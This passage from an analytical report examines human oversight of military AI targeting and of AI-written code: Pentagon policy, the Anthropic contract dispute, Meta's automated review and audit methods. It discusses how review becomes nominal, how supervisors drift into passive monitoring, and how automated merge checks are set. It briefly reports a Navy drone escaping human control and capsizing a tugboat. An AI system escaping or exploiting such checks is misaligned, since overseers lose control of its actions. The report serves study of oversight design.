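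CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that leads from detection to strike as a weapon system itself. That would require a new definition, but it could extend the directive's testing requirements to the stage where human review is most likely to be nominal.

### What counts as appropriate judgment

The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify the wording. The US government defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, arguing that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and situation.

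According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment in this sense requires people to make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander might send the drone into the valley for two hours, knowing that civilians have left and that the drone rarely confuses rocket trucks with other vehicles. This could count as appropriate judgment, even though nobody sees the truck before the drone destroys it. Sending the same drone over a market town might not, but the directive has no test that separates the two cases.

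It also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request instructions from the operator. The controls must make clear what the weapon will do and what the operator has to do. Developers must also test the weapon in realistic conditions. In 2024, Maven's algorithms reportedly recognised a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather but only 30 percent in snow, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026). The figures are old, but they show how much testing only in good weather could miss.

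Pentagon officials have described the directive as stricter than it is. One said that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator after activation. That statement is true only if switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop. DiNapoli's example of cruise control raised the same ambiguity. The Pentagon is more explicit about AI-written code, and requires a person to approve every change to a function critical to safety or security.

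### Senior reviews and who carries them out

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before forces can use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Pentagon's head of research in the first review and its head of acquisition in the second.

Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training and the legal review. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This partly addresses the problem of software that changes after its review, but someone still has to recognise when an update is large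 enough to require new approval.

These officials approve a type of weapon, not individual attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive their review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has required the Pentagon to report any waiver and, each year until 2029, to report on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Legislators can therefore find out if waivers become routine, but the law doesn't let them block one.

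The process depends on people who have time to carry it out. The Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of the testing, according to the Brennan Center. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of the projects said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

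The survey doesn't show that anyone broke the directive. Some projects were at an early stage, some were not weapons, and the principles come from a non-binding 2021 memo. But the group that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

### An overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so the new version was due on 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires a review every year. The memorandum gives little detail about what should change. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for reliable and controllable systems. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A person on the loop could do both without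 approving any individual attack.

The Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which cites the Washington Post. There was still no public sign of one in early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. Even the defence committees in Congress might not know about a change immediately, because the law gives the Pentagon 30 days to tell them.

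Meanwhile, the department has moved ahead with a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed services' separate drone programmes under one headquarters. Under a memo of 30 November, officials had until 7 January to send Trump a choice of commander, and the command was to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the department keeps to that schedule and the directive is delayed further, officials could be building the command before they know which rules will apply to its weapons.

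In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned that a rushed update to the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the country where it happened would restrict American forces' use of its bases or airspace. He also asked how the new directive would prevent harm from AI targeting recommendations, which the current one apparently doesn't cover.

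Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Armed forces have a strong interest in weapons that don't shoot down their own aircraft, but in 2003 the US Army still took the Patriot to Iraq with identification equipment that had performed very poorly in training. Horowitz also wants Congress to put into law that people make the decision to use force.

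### What the new targeting doctrine expects

The joint targeting doctrine matters more for Maven than the directive does, because it governs how American forces choose what to attack, while the directive governs weapons. The doctrine's April 2026 revision treats a human in the loop as current practice but expects AI to initiate actions in future. According to Bloomberg's report in NDTV, the revision also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". That passage is a forecast and not an order, since it appears in a new chapter on the future of targeting.

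The doctrine also warns commanders not to rely too much on AI output without human oversight. According to the doctrine, relying on AI exclusively raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't supply any. Whatever tools they use, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks and for obeying the law of war. The doctrine doesn't set a limit on how old a picture can be before someone has to replace it.

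The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the statement describes current practice and the chapter is about the future. The statement doesn't specify which decisions are critical. Approving a strike must be one, but software may also determine which of 5,000 possible targets an officer sees first, or which messages are left out of a summary.

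Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a conference in November that "we have to have appropriate human judgment at every level". He also said the military relies less on AI to develop targets than on intelligence reports, satellite images and other human-led work, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. Other officials have credited Maven with helping to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in four days. These accounts are easiest to reconcile if people had found most of those targets before the war and Maven mainly organised the attacks on them.

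### What Congress might add

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own rules for autonomous weapons and military AI on 10 June, as part of the annual defence bill. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to slow adoption. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the systems it covers would have to:

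- let human operators supervise them, intervene and end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The records would be especially useful because the military could not say whether AI had contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The bill would also create a central store of data on failures and near misses, and write the directive's review process into law so that the Pentagon could not drop it when updating the directive. It would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

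Unlike the directive, the bill covers AI that plans attacks as well as AI in weapons. NOTUS reports that the bill would bar the military from using AI to plan an attack without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that the text doesn't describe that judgment. The four requirements above concern equipment and records, so an army could meet all of them and still give an officer 20 seconds to approve a person as a target.

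The bill had not reached the Senate floor in June and was still pending in early December. The bill's support for the new command looked uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The command is a separate provision, so its difficulties are weak evidence about whether the rules on human judgment will pass. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

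The rules could easily return. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Senator Jack Reed is in line to lead the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Most of the committee's text came from a bill by Reed and fellow Democrat Chris Coons, and Republicans on the committee accepted it. But a new law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

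### The British debate

In June, British defence officials were considering lifting the requirement that people always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", though this was not ministry policy. Semafor reported that other NATO countries were having similar debates.

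This argument, like the similar one about China and Russia, is a better reason to let a ship's defences fire without approval than to stop checking a headquarters before attacking it. Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so its forces must do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever national policy requires. If the ministry dropped the rule that a person must choose the target, it would still have to show how its forces would verify it.

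It would also need to know whether the change led to more civilian deaths. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Iain Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, no one could use results from British operations to argue for or against the change.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic tried to get a stricter limit through its contract. In January 2026, American forces reportedly used Claude when they attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The company then asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Brennan Center says the surveillance could have involved analysing location and financial records the military had bought from private companies.

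The Pentagon rejected both limits on 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began. It then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which shut the company out of defence contracts. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the rejection a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. But the Pentagon may have objected to a supplier setting the limits rather than to the limits themselves.

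According to NDTV, Anthropic argued on weapons that the technology was not yet reliable enough and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The second argument, like the ICRC's objection of principle, would still apply if the models became reliable.

The Pentagon can reply that the directive already requires it to test autonomous weapons before using them, so the supplier doesn't need to judge whether they are reliable. A supplier usually knows more about its model's failures, but the military knows more about where it will use the weapon and what would happen if it didn't. The cuts to the testing office make it riskier to leave that judgment to the Pentagon alone.

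Anthropic's limit also depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Under the directive, the ship's gun is an autonomous weapon even though a sailor can stop it. A company might be willing to support that gun but not the drone in the valley, and the contract would then have to distinguish between them.

### The government's case against supplier limits

Trump's June memorandum sets out the government's main objection. To protect American forces, agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system they depend on. A company also may not make major changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The concern is serious because, if a supplier could change a model during a war so that it refused to rank targets near towns, staff might discover the change only when they needed the ranking.

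Another argument is about democratic accountability. According to the memorandum, the military's authority passes in an unbroken chain from elected leaders to the people who carry out a mission. A company's managers are not part of that chain. Voters can replace a government if they dislike how it uses force, but they can't replace a company's chief executive.

The concern that a supplier might disable a system is weaker when applied to a written promise. If a contract barred the use of Claude in autonomous weapons and the Pentagon ignored it, Anthropic could sue or refuse to renew, but the contract itself would not enable it to stop a drone in flight. The democratic argument applies to written promises, though a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. The Pentagon eventually did this, and Michael says it was not hard. A designation that keeps the supplier out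 of other defence work needs a stronger justification than buying elsewhere does.

The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). None of the policies listed in the memorandum mentions limits on use, but a company deciding whether to ask for such limits would have to consider that officials might read it the same way.

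### Conflicting court rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in court, arguing among other things that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

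The appeals ruling didn't automatically overturn the Californian one, because the designations rest on different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, and Michael said again that month that he considered the company a national security risk.

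The appeals majority's reasoning could apply beyond Anthropic, since any company that updates its own model can influence it to some degree. If that is enough to make a supplier a security risk, the government could use the same argument against almost any supplier, including those that set no limits on use.

### Limits that OpenAI says it obtained

OpenAI said in July that its contracts with the Pentagon bar the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", for mass domestic surveillance or for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These terms resemble the two limits that the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic, and the department was still using OpenAI's models in November.

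If OpenAI's description is accurate, a supplier can ask for more than the directive requires and keep its contract. In that case, the Pentagon doesn't object to every written limit. It may have objected to Anthropic's wording, or to the company having a say in what the wording meant. A ban on "directing" autonomous weapons is open to interpretation. A model that steers the drone towards a truck clearly directs it, but a model that only describes the trucks in the drone's video might not, even if other software then fires at whatever matches the description.

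A contract also binds only the parties to it. The Pentagon can use another company's model for a task that OpenAI forbids, unless every capable supplier insists on the same term. OpenAI says companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone. It also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and a law would apply no matter which model the Pentagon bought.

### Whether a human approver is enough

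Anthropic's limit on weapons would have kept a person in charge of the final decision to use force. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Rosa Villar, who researches AI targeting and international law at the University of Aberdeen, argues that this is a weak safeguard. Villar distinguishes control, which includes being able to intervene in time, from judgment, which means working out whether an attack is lawful in the circumstances. An officer who can press "deny" has some control but may know too little to exercise judgment.

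Her example is a civilian who takes part in the fighting. Under humanitarian law, he loses his protection from attack only while he takes part. Suppose software lists a man as a target because his phone was near a militia's phones on six nights. The officer sees the man's name, his location and a recommendation. To decide whether the attack is lawful, the officer needs to know what the man was doing on those nights and what he is doing now, and the recommendation doesn't include either.

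Villar concludes that decision support systems can weaken human judgment as much as autonomous weapons do. She overstates the case when she writes that AI cannot infer context. A current language model could infer from the man's messages that he was delivering bread. But an officer who saw only the recommendation could not tell whether the model had processed those messages. She also argues that armies use human approval to make controversial systems seem legitimate. That may be one effect, but armies also needed help processing the volume of intelligence.

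Her objection applies to Anthropic's work for the Pentagon. Claude was part of Maven, where people formally approved the targets, and neither of the company's two limits would have prevented that use. OpenAI's ban on high-stakes automated decisions might not prevent it either, because an officer formally makes the decision.

Villar does not object to software that only displays sensor data and leaves people to identify lawful targets. A supplier that took her argument seriously could ask for a different contract term, requiring that officers can open the messages and pictures behind each recommendation and have time to review them before approving it.

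## Where should people's judgement go if they cannot check every output?

Letting officers open the evidence behind each recommendation helps only if there are few enough recommendations to read. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that a force that has too many to read has two honest options. It can slow the system down or narrow its task until people can really review the results, or it can admit that the machine is deciding and design its controls accordingly.

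The piece's example of the dishonest option is Microsoft's maintenance of American government systems. Microsoft used engineers in China and hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts often didn't understand what they were entering, so their approval was nominal.

### How the two fields differ

How much review an output needs depends on what happens when it is wrong, and code varies on this as much as targets do.

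| | Wording on a shop's website | Software in a hospital ventilator | A strike on a building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo a mistake? | Yes, in minutes | They can fix the code but not the injury | No |
| Can they test it beforehand? | Yes, on a few customers | Yes, on a test machine, but not for every patient | They can test the software but not the strike |
| How soon does an error show? | Usually within days | Perhaps only when a patient gets worse | Sometimes never |
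| Is an opponent trying to cause errors? | Rarely | Possibly, if it is on a network | Usually |
| Who bears the harm? | Customers and the company | Patients | People near the target |

Ventilator software has more in common with a military strike than with website code, because errors in it can kill people. Missile guidance software is also code. A single level of review for all code would be too strict for websites or too loose for ventilators.

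Opponents make targeting harder by hiding targets, a problem most programmers never face. A Ukrainian interviewee told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Good results on a test range may not last once the enemy knows how the software identifies targets. Attackers also study other software, but few of them care about details such as the wording on a shop's website.

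How hard an organisation looks for its mistakes depends partly on who they harm. A shop that charges people twice will hear from them and may lose their business. If an army kills someone abroad by mistake, the person's family cannot put the same pressure on it.

Waiting for review can do harm too. According to an industry tracker cited by The Cipher Brief, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A team that spends two days reviewing an AI-written security patch may leave its customers open to attack during that time. If the patch affects only an isolated system and the team can reverse it, releasing it first and reviewing it afterwards may be safer.

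### Review in proportion to possible harm

Osmani recommends that teams sort changes by how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A change to a setting might get an automatic check and a glance. A change to payments would get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who knows that system. Many reviewers already work roughly this way. Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers choose which AI-written changes to spend time on by looking at the evidence, scope, ownership and risk, and not simply at whether an AI wrote them.

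Meta, the owner of Facebook, has done this on a very large scale, as Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe. An AI-written change has to pass several checks before it can merge without a human reviewer:

1. It must not touch certain kinds of code, such as code that falls under financial-reporting rules.
2. A model trained to predict which changes will cause incidents must rank it among the less risky ones. The cut-off varies with the source of the change.
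3. An AI reviewer must classify every part of it as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
4. It then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

Agents that repeatedly make the same type of change also need a clean record for that type over the previous 60 days, and Meta caps how many of these changes they can merge in a day.

The system has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000. Engineers reverted them at a third of the rate of other changes, and they caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Meta had selected these changes for being safe, so the lower rates don't show that the system reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk model that flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident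 as the rest, whoever reviewed them. The other 40 percent of harmful changes would be among those the model had not flagged.

### Forty hours for 400 changes

Suppose that each week an online shop's engineers have 40 hours for review and its AI agents produce 400 changes of 100 lines each. At 300 lines an hour, reading one change takes 20 minutes, so the team can read 120 of the 400. Forty changes are high-risk (payments and passwords), 120 are medium-risk (search and order history) and 240 are low-risk (wording and layout).

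If reviewers divide 40 hours equally among all the changes, they spend six minutes on each and read 30 of its 100 lines. If they prioritize by risk, they can fully read all 40 high-risk changes, half of the medium-risk ones and a random 20 of the low-risk ones in the same time.

| Risk | Total lines | Unread with equal review | Unread with risk-based review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4,000 | 2,800 | 0 |
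| Medium | 12,000 | 8,400 | 6,000 |
| Low | 24,000 | 16,800 | 22,000 |
| All | 40,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |

Equal review and risk-based review leave the same amount of code unread. If 5 percent of changes at each risk level contain a bug, and reviewers catch 70 percent of the bugs in the lines they read, both methods catch about four of the 20 bugs, but risk-based review catches more of those in high-risk code. If a bug costs $50,000 in high-risk code, $1,000 in medium-risk code and $100 in low-risk code, equal review prevents about $22,500 of damage a week and risk-based review about $72,000.

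This advantage depends on sorting the changes correctly. Suppose four of the 240 "low-risk" changes are really high-risk, such as an edit to a shared date function that the password page relies on. The 20 changes picked at random have about a 30 percent chance of including at least one of the four. If the team made the same mistake every week, that chance would rise to about 75 percent over four weeks. The random sample is therefore mainly useful for testing the sorting, since the bugs it finds in ordinary low-risk code would do little harm.

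AI reviewers can still check code that people don't read. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of the places in the code that they flagged, 93.4 percent were flagged by only one reviewer. Using two different reviewers should therefore catch more problems than using one, though some of those flags may have been false alarms.

An army has less freedom than a software team to skip reviews. Humanitarian law requires every feasible check on every target, so low-risk targets could get a shorter review but would still need one. Sorting targets by risk also depends on records that may be wrong. The school in Minab, for example, could easily have looked like a routine military target. It would be safer to sort targets by facts that don't depend on how they are labelled, such as the age of the latest picture, the distance to the nearest homes and whether the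 target can move.

### Rules that people set beforehand

Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, thinks the last moment before a strike is the worst time to rely on human judgement. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, he imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. They have to judge each van by its movements, its timing and whether it behaves unusually for the area. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition, under stress and often without sleep.

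Any method of identifying threats will miss some and raise some false alarms. Suppose 1,000 white vans drive through a district and ten carry explosives. At one setting, targeting software flags nine of the ten and 50 harmless vans. At a stricter setting, it flags six of the ten and five harmless vans. The stricter setting lets three more bombs through and spares 45 innocent drivers. Santoro argues that the choice of setting should reflect doctrine, the rules of engagement and political accountability, and that armies should make it in advance because individual soldiers under pressure will not make it consistently.

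Soldiers mistake civilians for fighters even without AI. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, describes troops who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper who took a farmer in a ditch for a fighter.

Santoro would still have people watch the system while it runs, looking for signs that it is drifting from its expected behaviour rather than second-guessing individual decisions. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, warns in a table that supervisors can slip into passive monitoring, and recommends fixed points for intervention and compulsory reviews. Supervisors may also have to react quickly. Hehir's *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026) describes a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for only three minutes and capsized a tugboat.

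In the van example, five of the 11 flagged vans are harmless even at the stricter setting. A flag could justify stopping a van at a roadblock, but not destroying it. The commander therefore has to decide in advance both the threshold for flagging a van and what the soldiers do after a flag.

Preset thresholds suit code better than targeting because programmers more often find out when they were wrong. Meta relaxed one threshold from the least risky 25 percent of changes to the least risky 50 percent while monitoring incidents and reverts, and could have tightened it again if either had risen. An army lacks this feedback if it never learns who was in the vans it destroyed.

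### Cases that nobody foresaw

The usual objection is that a rule covers only the situations imagined by the people who wrote it. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly believed that a computerised warning of an American missile launch was false and decided not to report it to his superiors. If he had followed a rule to report every such warning, they would have received a false alarm.

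Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a single operator under extreme pressure is unlikely to do better. This is a good reply when the operator has to work out what is happening. But sometimes the operator only has to notice that something is odd and hold fire, as Petrov in effect did. Engineers can program a system to stop when its estimated uncertainty is high, but that helps only if the estimate is reliable.

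Santoro's argument also applies only to operators who know no more than the system does. A soldier who recognises the van's driver as a neighbour has information the system lacks, while an officer reading the system's summary does not. The case for a human override is therefore strongest where the person has a separate source of evidence.

Even separate sources of evidence can agree and still mislead. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

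Ramos nevertheless wants people to keep making such decisions in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His mistake fits poorly with his case for human judgement, but it supports his argument that AI could have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports. He would still have made the decision, but he would have had a reason to doubt it.

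AI agents may make it harder for people to make decisions in advance. BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* argues that agents built on language models pursue goals and accumulate memories as they work, so neither the developer's nor the commander's intentions can fully explain a particular result. This objection applies more strongly to an agent that plans a whole attack than to software that only scores vans. Nobody can list everything such an agent might decide, so a preset rule would have to limit what it can do, for example by confining it to an area.

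### Which judgements should stay human

In War on the Rocks, Dan Summers argues that Western armies can't keep their present form of oversight and also use AI at full speed. He wants armies to redesign that oversight and allied governments to agree, before the systems are fully in place, on which judgements must stay human.

Summers takes his main candidate for where human judgement should go from British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether it should. He imagines a commander responsible for many deaths who is hiding in a compound. A strike would be lawful, but the compound is near an important cultural site, and the commander is in contact with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire. Killing him would almost certainly end those talks. Then the commander prepares to leave, and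 nobody knows where he is going. Summers believes that no algorithm can resolve this and that a person must decide and answer for the result.

The example is persuasive about who should decide, but an ordinary approving officer might not know about the secret talks. Leaving the decision to a human would help little unless that person knew about them, and someone who did might not decide before the commander left. Governments could partly address this by listing in advance the people and places that can be attacked only with higher-level approval.

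Software teams can also keep people responsible for deciding whether a change is the right one to build, as Osmani proposes, even when AI reviewers check whether the code works. For example, an agent can correctly write a feature that stores every customer's location for ten years, but somebody at the company should decide whether to collect the data at all. They can do so without reading the code.

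Summers would also use AI to strengthen oversight, by having a second system continually challenge proposed targets on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. He acknowledges that AI can determine which options a commander sees, and that questioning its output may use up the time it saved. If the second system relied on the same database as the first, it could repeat the same errors. It would be more useful if it had to look for evidence elsewhere, such as on a school's website.

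### Audits and planted errors

People can estimate how many errors get through by auditing a random sample of outputs. American rules require this for cervical smears, which laboratory staff examine for signs of cancer. According to the text on OMB.report, a supervisor must recheck 10 percent of the cases that a screener passes as normal and use the results to set the screener's workload.

A software team can audit code changes after merging them because it can still withdraw the bad ones, but an army has to audit its targets before the strike. Suppose a separate team picks 50 targets at random from a list of 1,000 and rebuilds the case for each from fresh sources. If 2 percent of the list is wrong, the sample has nearly a two-in-three chance of containing at least one mistake. If the team finds one, it should check a much larger sample.

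Commanders also need to decide in advance what result would make them stop using a list. Israeli officers told +972 that the army relied on Lavender despite knowing its error rate.

Managers can measure whether reviewers are paying attention by adding known bugs to the review queue. If a reviewer approves one, the software removes it before it can reach customers. The results take time to become useful, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted bugs could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. Planted bugs may also be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes.

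In targeting, an error planted to test reviewers could kill people if the safeguard against acting on it failed. An army could put a known clinic on a training copy of the target list, but never on a list that could be used to order a strike. Reviewers who know they are looking at a copy may be more careful than usual, so the test would probably overstate how well they catch real errors.

### Limits on speed and volume

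Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. The rule would exempt defences that have to react immediately, and commanders could waive it. Five seconds might prevent someone from pressing a button by reflex, but it would not ensure a real review, since the Israeli officer who called himself a rubber stamp took about 20 seconds.

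Time pressure seems to make people defer more to AI. In the opinion piece *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania experiment in which a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would follow a faulty AI. Someone who would otherwise follow it half the time would then do so three-quarters of the time. This is a reason to remove deadlines where possible, but making people wait doesn't give them anything to examine. A programmer can also satisfy a 20-minute minimum by leaving the page open without reading the code.

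A limit on how many items each person reviews is harder to evade. Federal rules on cervical smears allow a screener at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and ASCT (2012) quotes the warning that employers must not treat this maximum as a target. New York State's draft standards from the Wadsworth Center (2026) set a stricter maximum of 80 slides over at least eight hours, or six minutes a slide.

When machines began to help screeners, regulators raised these limits to 200 slides a day for one device and 170 for another, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. A research review summarised in CAP Today later concluded that the faster pace cancelled out the accuracy the machines had added. The same could happen with AI if targeting software halves the work of checking a building and a commander then doubles the number of buildings to check, which would leave the people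 inside no safer.

A limit would not necessarily prevent a large attack. If checking a fixed target takes 15 minutes, one reviewer can check 32 in an eight-hour shift, and eight reviewers can check more than 1,000 in four days. Commanders would have to start earlier, assign more reviewers or accept a shorter list. But the limit would restrict how quickly forces could attack targets that appear during the fighting, so it would need an exception for launchers that are about to fire.

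### Old data and missing records

A check on the age of data would have been relevant in Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence there as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Officials reportedly bypassed the software's alerts, so a stronger check would block the target until someone obtained a recent picture or a named commander overrode the block and recorded why.

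A check for outdated targets has to use the date of the picture. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that analysts had reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. A check on the date of the last review might therefore have passed the entry, while a check on the picture's date would have stopped it. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

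Software teams have a similar problem with old instructions, like the outdated wiki that misled an agent at Amazon. They can refuse to review a change that comes without current evidence. Osmani wants every change to include a statement of its purpose, its test results and proof that someone or something ran it. A targeting cell could likewise return any proposed target that lacked a recent picture, giving its reviewers more time for the others.

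Records let people learn from the errors that still occur. Osmani suggests that agents attach a log of what they were trying to do and which alternatives they rejected. Summers points to the American review of a mistaken 2021 strike in Kabul, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed.

Someone also has to read the records. After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally review all the relevant pictures and intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July nobody had ordered this review for Minab. A US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Investigators had submitted their findings in April, but senators were still demanding them in a July letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). According to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers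 see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, while its commanders were still launching strikes against Iran.
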